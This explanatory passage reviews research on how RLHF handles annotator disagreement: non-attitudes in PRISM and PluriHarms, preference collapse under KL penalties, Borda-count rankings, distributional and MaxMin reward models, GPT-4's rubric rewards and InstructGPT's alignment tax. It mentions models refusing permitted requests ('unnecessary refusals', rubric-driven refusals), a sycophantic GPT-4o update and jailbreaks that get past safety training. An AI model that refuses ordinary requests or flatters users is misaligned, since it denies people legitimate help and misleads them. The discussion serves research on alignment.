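Annotators would still disagree about some answers even if they all read the instructions the same way. A 2024 survey of young Malaysians by the Merdeka Center, a polling organisation, found that 49% supported special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. If a model took a side, annotators' judgements of its answer would probably depend a good deal on where a company recruited them.

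Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, cite the survey as background to a study of how Malaysians judge model responses. They mention that even the year of Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Three people saw each prompt with three responses and marked each response as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. Chua and colleagues concluded that picking a single winner discards responses that most people accept.

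The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants approved the response in 625 of 963 ratings, or 65%. If they had approved responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority approval. Their written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended the losing responses on coherent practical or cultural grounds. But Chua and colleagues assigned prompts at random, not by ethnic group or region, so the study cannot show how much participants' backgrounds affected their judgements.

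The study does show a problem with forced comparisons. An annotator who finds both responses acceptable still has to pick one, and may choose based on a minor difference. If another annotator who also accepts both picks the other, the data will show a disagreement even though the two annotators hardly disagree.

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, covers a much wider range of people, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that preferences about model responses are subjective and depend on context. Some participants scored the same response more than once, so Ghafouri and colleagues could check whether their scores were consistent.

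### Judgements with no preference behind them

RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences, that the task captures them, and that combining the answers recovers what people want. Others had already questioned the third assumption, and Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work in psychology found that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, they choose differently when the same treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10%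 mortality rate". A constructed preference still has some meaning, but it may change with the wording of the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in existing data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response, by the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases by hand:

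- Non-attitudes (25 cases). One person scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- Constructed preferences (14 cases). One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. It could seem balanced or evasive.
- Measurement artefacts (4 cases), such as a score of 47 and a score of 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. The 1 was a fair score for a failed reply, but the person had probably not read it carefully when giving the 47.
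- A genuine but unsettled view (1 case), about whether a model should agree with a political statement.

The 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all annotators' judgements. The sorting also relied on the researchers' opinion of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content. They considered this implausible for greetings, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

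PRISM does not make clear how often people contradicted themselves. Its main results count 136 of 683 pairs of scores (20%) as inconsistent, but an appendix gives 55% of about 44,000 pairs, using the same threshold for similarity between prompts. The larger count may include different responses to similar prompts, in which case many of the differences in score would be reasonable.

A separate test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers picked three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. About 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

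The averages for individual pairs are more informative. On two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average only moved from 48.2 to 49.3 because the changes cancelled out, as random noise would. On the reactor requests, 24% changed their rating by that much and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so collecting more ratings would not remove the effect of the wording. However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and maximising a reactor's power arguably sounds more like ordinary engineering than ignoring its alarms does.

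### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Both figures are less clear than they sound, but if they are right, inconsistency would make the combined judgements more permissive as well as noisier.

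The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half the gap.

To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11, compared with drawing from everyone. The researchers don't explain how these counts give 18.6%. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and the two counts together are 18.6% of about 150, so the 18.6% may include flips from removing either half. They also don't report how many verdicts flip when half the annotators are removed at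 random, which would probably change some close verdicts too.

A larger problem is that the test measures "inconsistency" across different questions, not across repeated answers to the same question. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. PluriHarms has one question about how a school records grades and another about which personal details it keeps on its pupils. An annotator who rates the second as much more harmful may be judging carefully, but this measure counts the difference as inconsistency. Someone who considers almost everything about pupils' privacy harmful would look more consistent. That could explain why the consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, even if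 nobody gave meaningless answers.

Most annotators' ratings also varied less within a theme than in random selections, which suggests that they had some settled views. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were, so a company could not use these traits to screen out inconsistent people. Ghafouri and colleagues reject inattention as a full explanation, because people who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving their ratings less weight, would produce a better reward model.

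They also concede that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another, and that many RLHF tasks are of this kind. They add that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. Both of their datasets consist of ratings rather than comparisons, and the PluriHarms ratings are of requests, not responses. Their challenge therefore does little to undermine the judgement that InstructGPT's sentence about the moon landing is better than GPT-3's list of further requests. It is stronger in cases like the cigarettes, where an annotator may never have thought about the question before.

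### Noise or information?

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that disagreement is noise, so each comparison has a right answer that annotators sometimes miss and that asking more people will usually reveal. Zhang and colleagues and Chua and colleagues argue that disagreement is information, in which case asking more people will only measure more precisely how annotators are divided. Ghafouri and colleagues' challenge applies to both views, because some annotators' choices may reveal neither a right answer nor a real division.

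Two annotators may disagree on a pair of responses either because their preferences differ or because neither has a stable preference. Agreement rates between annotators can't distinguish these explanations, but asking the same person again can. Suppose annotators agree with one another 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did. If each of them repeats their own choice 95% of the time, most of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between people. If they repeat it only 73% of the time, the agreement rate is no evidence of lasting differences, since people with identical preferences who were equally inconsistent would disagree just as often.

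*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer responses that draw on personal information a model has stored about them. In a small follow-up test, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The queries came from their own ChatGPT histories, so uncertainty about what some other user wanted can't explain the changes.

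With ten people and 75 pairs, the 68% figure could be off by more than 10 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so not every change was a reversal. Still, if slight preferences are this unstable, Anthropic had good reason to discard the weakest ones from its data.

Repeating the question is not enough on its own, because someone who constructs a preference from the wording may construct the same one again. Different causes of disagreement should produce different results across several tests:

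| Cause of disagreement | Same pair, days later | Same content, new wording | Shared definition of the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or no preference | Choice often changes | Choice often changes | Little effect |
| Preference constructed on the spot | Choice may change | Choice follows the wording | May help |
| Lasting difference in taste or values | Choice stays the same | Choice stays the same | Disagreement remains |
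| Different readings of a word | Choice stays the same | Choice stays the same | Disagreement shrinks |

Another useful check is to reverse the order of the two responses. If an annotator's choice changes with the order, the choice reflects how the responses were presented and not what they contain.

The simplest of these tests is to have annotators judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answer. For a project with 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to spot someone answering almost at random but too few to rank careful annotators. Yet widely used RLHF datasets rarely include repeat judgements of the same response by the same person, so for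 most of them nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is noise.

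## What training does with disagreement, and the alternatives

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. A reward model gives each response one score, so it can represent this split only as a difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then favors the higher-scoring response, and at common settings the best policy produces A almost every time.

### From a 60–40 split to near-unanimity

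Let d be the score of A minus the score of B. The reward model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability σ(d), so its average loss over many annotators is:

loss(d) = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − 0.6, which reaches zero when the predicted probability equals the share of votes. The best-fitting gap is therefore:

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when annotators belong to several groups, the reward model's fitted preference probability is the average of the groups' preference rates, weighted by each group's share of the data. The reward model therefore can't distinguish a population in which everyone chooses A 60% of the time from one in which 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B.

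The reward model has still recorded the size of the majority correctly. The distortion comes in the next step. Under the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, the odds of A against B are the SFT model's odds multiplied by exp(d/β). If the SFT model writes A and B equally often, this gives:

π*(A) / π*(B) = exp(d/β) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

When β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to one, so the policy writes A 98% of the time. The table shows how often it writes A for other values of β and other splits.

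| β | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5% | 55% | 75% |
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The policy reproduces the split when β is 1 and exaggerates it when β is lower. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and proposes a different penalty, meant to match the policy's probabilities to people's preferences.

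Raising β to 1 would be a crude solution. OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT, and annotators gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 2. The exaggeration is also often useful. If 60% of annotators pick the right answer to an arithmetic problem, users want the right answer every time, not 60% of the time. But the same β applies to the question about cheap cigarettes, where the other 40% may not be mistaken.

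Actual training can fall short of these percentages. If the SFT model is ten times as likely to write B as A, the best policy at a β of 0.1 writes A 85% of the time. Developers also usually stop training before the policy reaches its optimum. OpenAI had only one judgement for most comparisons, so the reward model could detect a 60–40 split only across many similar pairs.

Reward models seem to be bad at distinguishing pairs of responses on which annotators disagree from pairs on which they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on combined labels to predict the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. The average gap in predicted score between the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Even when most annotators had called a tie, the gap was 0.86. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem.

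Taking a majority vote before training widens the reward gap further. If three annotators drawn from the 60–40 population judge each pair, the majority picks A about 65% of the time. The best-fitting gap rises to 0.61, and the policy with β at 0.1 produces A 99.8% of the time.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison also gives a mild preference the same weight as an urgent need. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but students who need the grant may not learn how to afford college.

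The table below uses invented numbers for this example, with 80 high-income students, 20 low-income students and three possible responses. The middle columns show the value of each response to each kind of student.

| Response | High-income students | Low-income students | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| The Pell Grant | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
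| General encouragement | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. 80% of students prefer essay tips to the grant, and all of them prefer essay tips to encouragement, so essay tips have a count of (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. The model ranks essay tips first, although the grant has the highest average value. If the grant were worth 100 to low-income students instead of 10, every comparison would stay the same, and so would the ranking.

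The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the ranking matches average value if people's departures from the average behave like random noise of the same kind for every response. Pooling is therefore most likely to go wrong when a response affects some people much more than others. They also proved that comparisons alone don't contain enough information to recover average values in general, so no algorithm can reliably fix this afterwards.

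Borda counts depend on which other responses annotators see. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to B, but the counts are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B wins. Without C, A would win. The 60% could also make A win by falsely ranking C above B, which would lower B's count to 0.4 and raise C's to 0.5. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but users might if they knew their feedback trained the model.

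Asking annotators for more than pairwise choices could recover some of the lost information. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when annotators differ, training needs judgements that compare three responses instead of two. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, but the reward model's loss treated each ranking as a set of pairs.

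Giving stronger feelings more weight can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn "could be quite dangerous". Annotators could also gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Giving each person one vote avoids this, but it fails the students who need the grant.

### Selection, coaching and rules before GPT-4

The simplest way to reduce disagreement before it reached the reward model was to choose annotators carefully and coach them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This helps if annotators disagree because they misread the instructions or miss errors. But training still exaggerates whatever split remains, so small changes in the annotators' views can have large effects. If coaching raises support for a response from 45% to 55%, the best policy with β at 0.1 goes from writing it 12% of the time to 88%.

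In 2022, DeepMind asked annotators more specific questions when training Sparrow, a dialogue model. The researchers wrote separate rules, such as a ban on threats, and collected judgements about each rule as well as overall preferences. A narrow question leaves less room for interpretation than "which response is better?" and doesn't require annotators to weigh safety against usefulness. The *Safe RLHF* data supports this approach, since its annotators agreed more often about helpfulness and about safety than about which response was better overall. Researchers still have to choose the rules and decide how much breaking one should count against a useful answer, but they can change that balance without collecting the judgements again.

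For GPT-4, OpenAI replaced the annotators with a model for some of these judgements. It used GPT-4 itself, without worked examples, as a set of classifiers called rule-based reward models, which rewarded the policy for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. Each classifier received the response, a rubric written by people (such as one that separates good refusals, bad refusals, disallowed content and safe answers) and, optionally, the prompt. OpenAI also mentions computing the best weights for these rewards, which suggests that it added a weighted sum of them to the ordinary reward, but it did not publish the weights. Alongside these classifiers, it used further supervised examples for weak areas, and advice and training data from over 50 outside experts who had tested the model in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk.

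Whoever writes a rubric can easily overrule the annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer an answer to a refusal, which makes the answer's reward 0.41 higher. If the rubric adds 1 to the refusal's reward, the refusal leads by 0.59. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the best policy then refuses about 380 times for every time it answers.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts that tend to draw toxic text from models, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

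These are large improvements, but they don't show how much the rubrics contributed, because GPT-4 also had a different base model, more human feedback and the experts' data. The first two figures measure compliance with OpenAI's policies, not whether people who disagree with those policies would consider GPT-4 safer. OpenAI also acknowledged that users could still get forbidden content with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

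One argument for rubrics is that somebody has to make these decisions, and a written rule is easier to examine than a preference spread over thousands of comparisons. A developer can also correct a rule in an afternoon, while changing the annotators' preferences may require new annotators. The case for rubrics is stronger if people outside the company can read the rules.

### Rewards that record disagreement

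Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed changing the reward model so that it predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, it predicts an average score, μ, and a spread, s. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ turns the result into a probability, much as σ does in the Bradley-Terry formula, but uses a bell-shaped normal distribution. A wide spread should mean that people disagree about the response, and the developer can then train the policy cautiously. Suppose one response has an average of 2 and a spread of 1.5, and another has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.2. If the developer uses the score that each response has only a 1% chance of falling below, the first gets −1.5 and the second gets 0.5, so training favours the second despite its lower average.

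The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, where some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained the reward models without information about which question each annotator had answered. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
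|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score categories, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version that predicted probabilities for a set of score categories cut the failure rate nearly in half, but its accuracy was two points lower. The improvement depended on the caution, because with average scores both new models failed more often than the standard one, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The researchers tested only the reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained on them would behave.

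The disagreement in that test came from two different questions. Zhang and colleagues tried the mean-and-spread version on annotators who had all answered the same question. It matched only 53% of annotators' choices on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65% to 68% for ordinary reward models. Given one pair on which people strongly disagreed and one on which they agreed, it would identify the divisive pair only about 55% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, where chance is 50%.

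Zhang and colleagues' own version also learned from ties and from how strongly each annotator preferred a response. It was as accurate as the ordinary models and identified the divisive pair 62% and 58% of the time. Another version, which predicted the distribution of ratings from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. That is too unreliable for deciding how to treat individual prompts but may be enough to select prompts for people to review.

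As a trial, the researchers reviewed the 50 prompts that this last model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses. In 21 of them, one model had complied and another had refused, and the judge had preferred the complying response every time. A developer that trains its model to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal could therefore lose points on the benchmark for those refusals.

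A wide spread of scores shows only that people disagree. Using the low end of the range effectively gives a minority a veto, which makes sense for questions about dangerous chemistry. For a question about cigarettes, the same caution could bring back the unnecessary refusals that OpenAI was trying to remove.

### Giving smaller groups more weight

Chakraborty and colleagues wanted a single model that serves every group reasonably well. They start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They then retrain each reward model on its own annotators' choices, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, each update uses the reward model of the group that the policy currently serves worst. The method is called MaxMin because it maximises the minimum reward across groups.

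To show why this might be necessary, they trained a single reward model on data from two groups with different preferences and varied the size of the majority. They used GPT-4 in place of human annotators.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

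When the majority was only twice the size of the minority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss.

In one test, the MaxMin policy beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. A policy trained on a single reward model with a 10-to-1 majority won 55% and 45%. MaxMin therefore raised the minority's win rate by 15 percentage points without lowering the majority's. Making the two groups equal in size achieved part of this improvement without MaxMin, with win rates of 56% and 52%.

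This is weak evidence about people. The two simulated groups had clearly defined tastes and were easy to separate, whereas real groups are less uniform. GPT-4 also judged the results, and there were only 50 test questions. It is also hard to decide which group is worst off, because comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score for one group would make it look content without changing any of its choices. Measuring each group's improvement over the starting model would remove this problem, but groups whose members choose more consistently would still have larger scores.

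The principle is also debatable, because it lets a very small group with extreme demands control the training. *MaxMin-RLHF* takes it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead looks for policies that cannot be made better for one group without becoming worse for another. That rules out wasteful compromises but usually leaves many policies to choose from. Voting rules can also disagree. In the earlier three-response example, majority rule would choose A, since 60% of annotators prefer it to each alternative, while the Borda count chooses B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Supporters of these methods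 can reply that RLHF already uses a voting rule, whether or not the developer chose it deliberately.

A developer could also fit rewards to individuals instead of looking for one answer for everyone. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, objecting that standard training averages over people's differences. This approach suits disagreements about length or technical level, but is less suitable for dangerous requests because the person asking may want the harmful answer. It could also make models more sycophantic.

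### Keeping more of each judgement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of handling disagreement, using real people's judgements. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, about three per response. On average across five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, raters gave different scores to 85% of the responses. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on differently processed versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o mini scored the models' outputs.

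| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than the majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it suppresses minority views. But averaging worked almost as well, even though an average merges minority views with the rest. Averaging preserves intermediate judgements and reduces random error, which could explain most of the benefit. The amount of data may also have mattered, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only about 260 unanimous cases. Lower toxicity doesn't show that a model represents more people's views.

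Another of their experiments supports collecting finer-grained judgements. Using a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers converted the ratings to agree or disagree and dropped the neutral ones.

The study also tested how raters' demographic group affected the models. The effect was small, with models trained on women's ratings 3.5 points less toxic, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on men's. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Giving each demographic group one reward model would therefore hide much of the disagreement inside the groups. MaxMin partly avoids this by grouping annotators according to their choices.

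Annotators can also mark each response as acceptable or not, as they did in the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues. When the researchers picked one winner per prompt, the response in the third position won on only 14 of 107 prompts, although a majority had accepted it on 73. In the 60–40 example, if everyone accepts both A and B, a reward based on acceptance scores them equally, and the best policy keeps the SFT model's proportions of A and B instead of writing A 98% of the time.

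Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they have not shown that this works in practice. An excellent answer and an adequate one also count the same if both are accepted. A developer could use comparisons to improve quality and acceptance judgements to avoid penalising responses that most people find reasonable. But the developer would still have to decide how many people must accept a response, and a majority threshold can exclude minorities here too.

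### Published rules

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that it wanted users to be able to customise its models within broad bounds, and that it would seek public input on those bounds. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, sets out such bounds. OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the document. In the October 2025 version, it invites public discussion and allows anyone to reuse the text.

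The rules have different levels of authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules, which mainly prohibit serious harms. OpenAI can vary the rules at the next level, and developers or users can change the defaults below those. Guidelines have the least authority, and a model can set them aside when the context implies that it should. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing.

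This arrangement deals well with disagreements about taste. If annotators split 60–40 over whether to explain a piece of code, the developer can choose a default and let users ask for the other version. It also limits personalisation, because OpenAI commits not to let customisation in its consumer products override anything above the guideline level, except where the law requires it. But users can't opt out of the root rules, so people who disagree about those must all accept the same answer.

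OpenAI invites the public to discuss its rules, but OpenAI still decides what to change. One of its stated aims is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm, which may not match the public's interests. It acknowledges that the published rules may leave out details and that its models do not yet fully follow them. But outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with a published rule, as Steven Adler did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

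## Evidence on capability from the models before GPT-4

A model can look more capable after RLHF because it gets more answers right (task capability) or because it responds better to plain requests (conversational capability). The results for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant are evidence about both, but they come from tests that measure different things.

Few-shot benchmarks are the best test of task capability, because the prompt includes several solved examples that show what an answer should look like. For example, one passage in DROP, a benchmark of reasoning about short texts, lists the share of a city's population in each age band. The question is which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". The few-shot prompt begins with four other passages and their answered questions. The zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, the passage and the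 question, so the score also depends on whether the model guesses the expected format.

Asking annotators which response they prefer mainly tests conversational capability. Annotators may notice wrong answers, but about 57% of OpenAI's customer prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, where an answer is usually right or wrong.

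### How much came before reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators liked plain GPT-3's responses least. Starting the prompt with a few examples of instructions and good responses improved them considerably, SFT improved them further, and PPO produced the best responses. Mixing pre-training text into PPO training made little difference to annotators' preferences.

Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and to that GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71 ± 4% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without that prompt.

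The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much each step contributed to the improvement. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a score difference of 1.73. Against GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, the difference shrinks to 0.90, so the prompt alone closed about 48% of the gap. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4 ± 2% of the time, a difference of 1.01, so SFT closed about 41%. The paper ranks SFT above prompting, so the order of these two shares is probably wrong, but the margins of error are wide enough to explain this. Either method alone seems to have closed roughly half the gap without reinforcement learning.

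The two researchers who competed to write the few-shot prompt spent only an hour each on it. A longer search might have found a prompt that closed more of the gap.

The kind of training data also mattered. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Annotators preferred the resulting models to the SFT model less than 30% of the time, although the SFT model was trained on only about 13,000 demonstrations. They preferred InstructGPT to each of the two models in nearly four out of five direct comparisons.

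Annotators also checked responses for particular faults. On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text, a response should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made something up in 21% of these responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often.

### What InstructGPT lost on benchmarks

The benchmark results were much less favourable. Researchers call a loss of performance caused by this kind of training an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable but less well-behaved models.

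The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The zero-shot score is before the slash and the few-shot score is after it. PPO-ptx is the version also trained on pre-training text. All scores are out of 100, but the benchmarks use different measures.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
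| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 42.6 / 45.4 | 45.2 / 48.8 | 34.5 / 36.0 | 41.6 / 47.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a conclusion) | 56.3 / 61.4 | 57.0 / 70.0 | 70.4 / 71.1 | 66.8 / 76.5 |

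Plain PPO lost about 18 points on few-shot SQuADv2 and 13 on few-shot translation. An unclear format can't easily explain these large losses, because the solved examples in the prompt had already shown the model what kind of answer to give.

Adding pre-training text recovered most of these losses. PPO-ptx recovered all of the few-shot loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the few-shot losses on DROP and translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Ouyang and colleagues reported that it still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, but on SQuADv2 it lagged only in the zero-shot setting.

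The largest remaining loss was on zero-shot DROP, where PPO-ptx scored 12 points below GPT-3. With solved examples in the prompt, the gap shrank to 2 points. The SFT model lost 12 points zero-shot and none few-shot. Evidently, these models could still do most of the reasoning but no longer gave answers in the expected form without examples.

The scoring method may have contributed. DROP compares the words in a response with the words in the expected answer. By the usual formula, "25 to 44, with 15.3% of people" would get 0.6 out of 1, because four of its seven words are not in the expected answer. A user might well prefer the longer response. Ouyang and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

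The losses are hard to divide precisely between SFT and PPO, because the PPO models did not start from the SFT model in the table. But more reinforcement learning seemed to increase the losses. When OpenAI trained 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx models for twice as long as usual, their scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

InstructGPT also improved on some benchmarks. It scored 15 points higher than GPT-3 on few-shot RTE, although that benchmark has only 277 questions and the largest GPT-3 had done worse on it than the 6-billion-parameter version. On TruthfulQA, with six solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave answers that were both truthful and informative 25% of the time, the SFT model 27% and InstructGPT 69%. Nearly all of that improvement came at the reinforcement learning stage. These percentages come from models trained to judge the answers, however,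 and Ouyang and colleagues described the improvement in human ratings as small but significant.

### Was it a cheaper investment than a larger model?

Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60, which together is less than 2% of GPT-3's total.

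Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They inferred that investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of language task OpenAI's customers brought.

Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but the smaller model scored lower on all eight of the InstructGPT paper's few-shot benchmarks. It got 56% on HellaSwag, compared with 79% for the large GPT-3, and 24 on DROP, compared with 35. RLHF took relatively little compute to produce responses that people preferred, but it did not make up for a hundredfold difference in size on tests of correct answers.

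### Anthropic's results at different sizes

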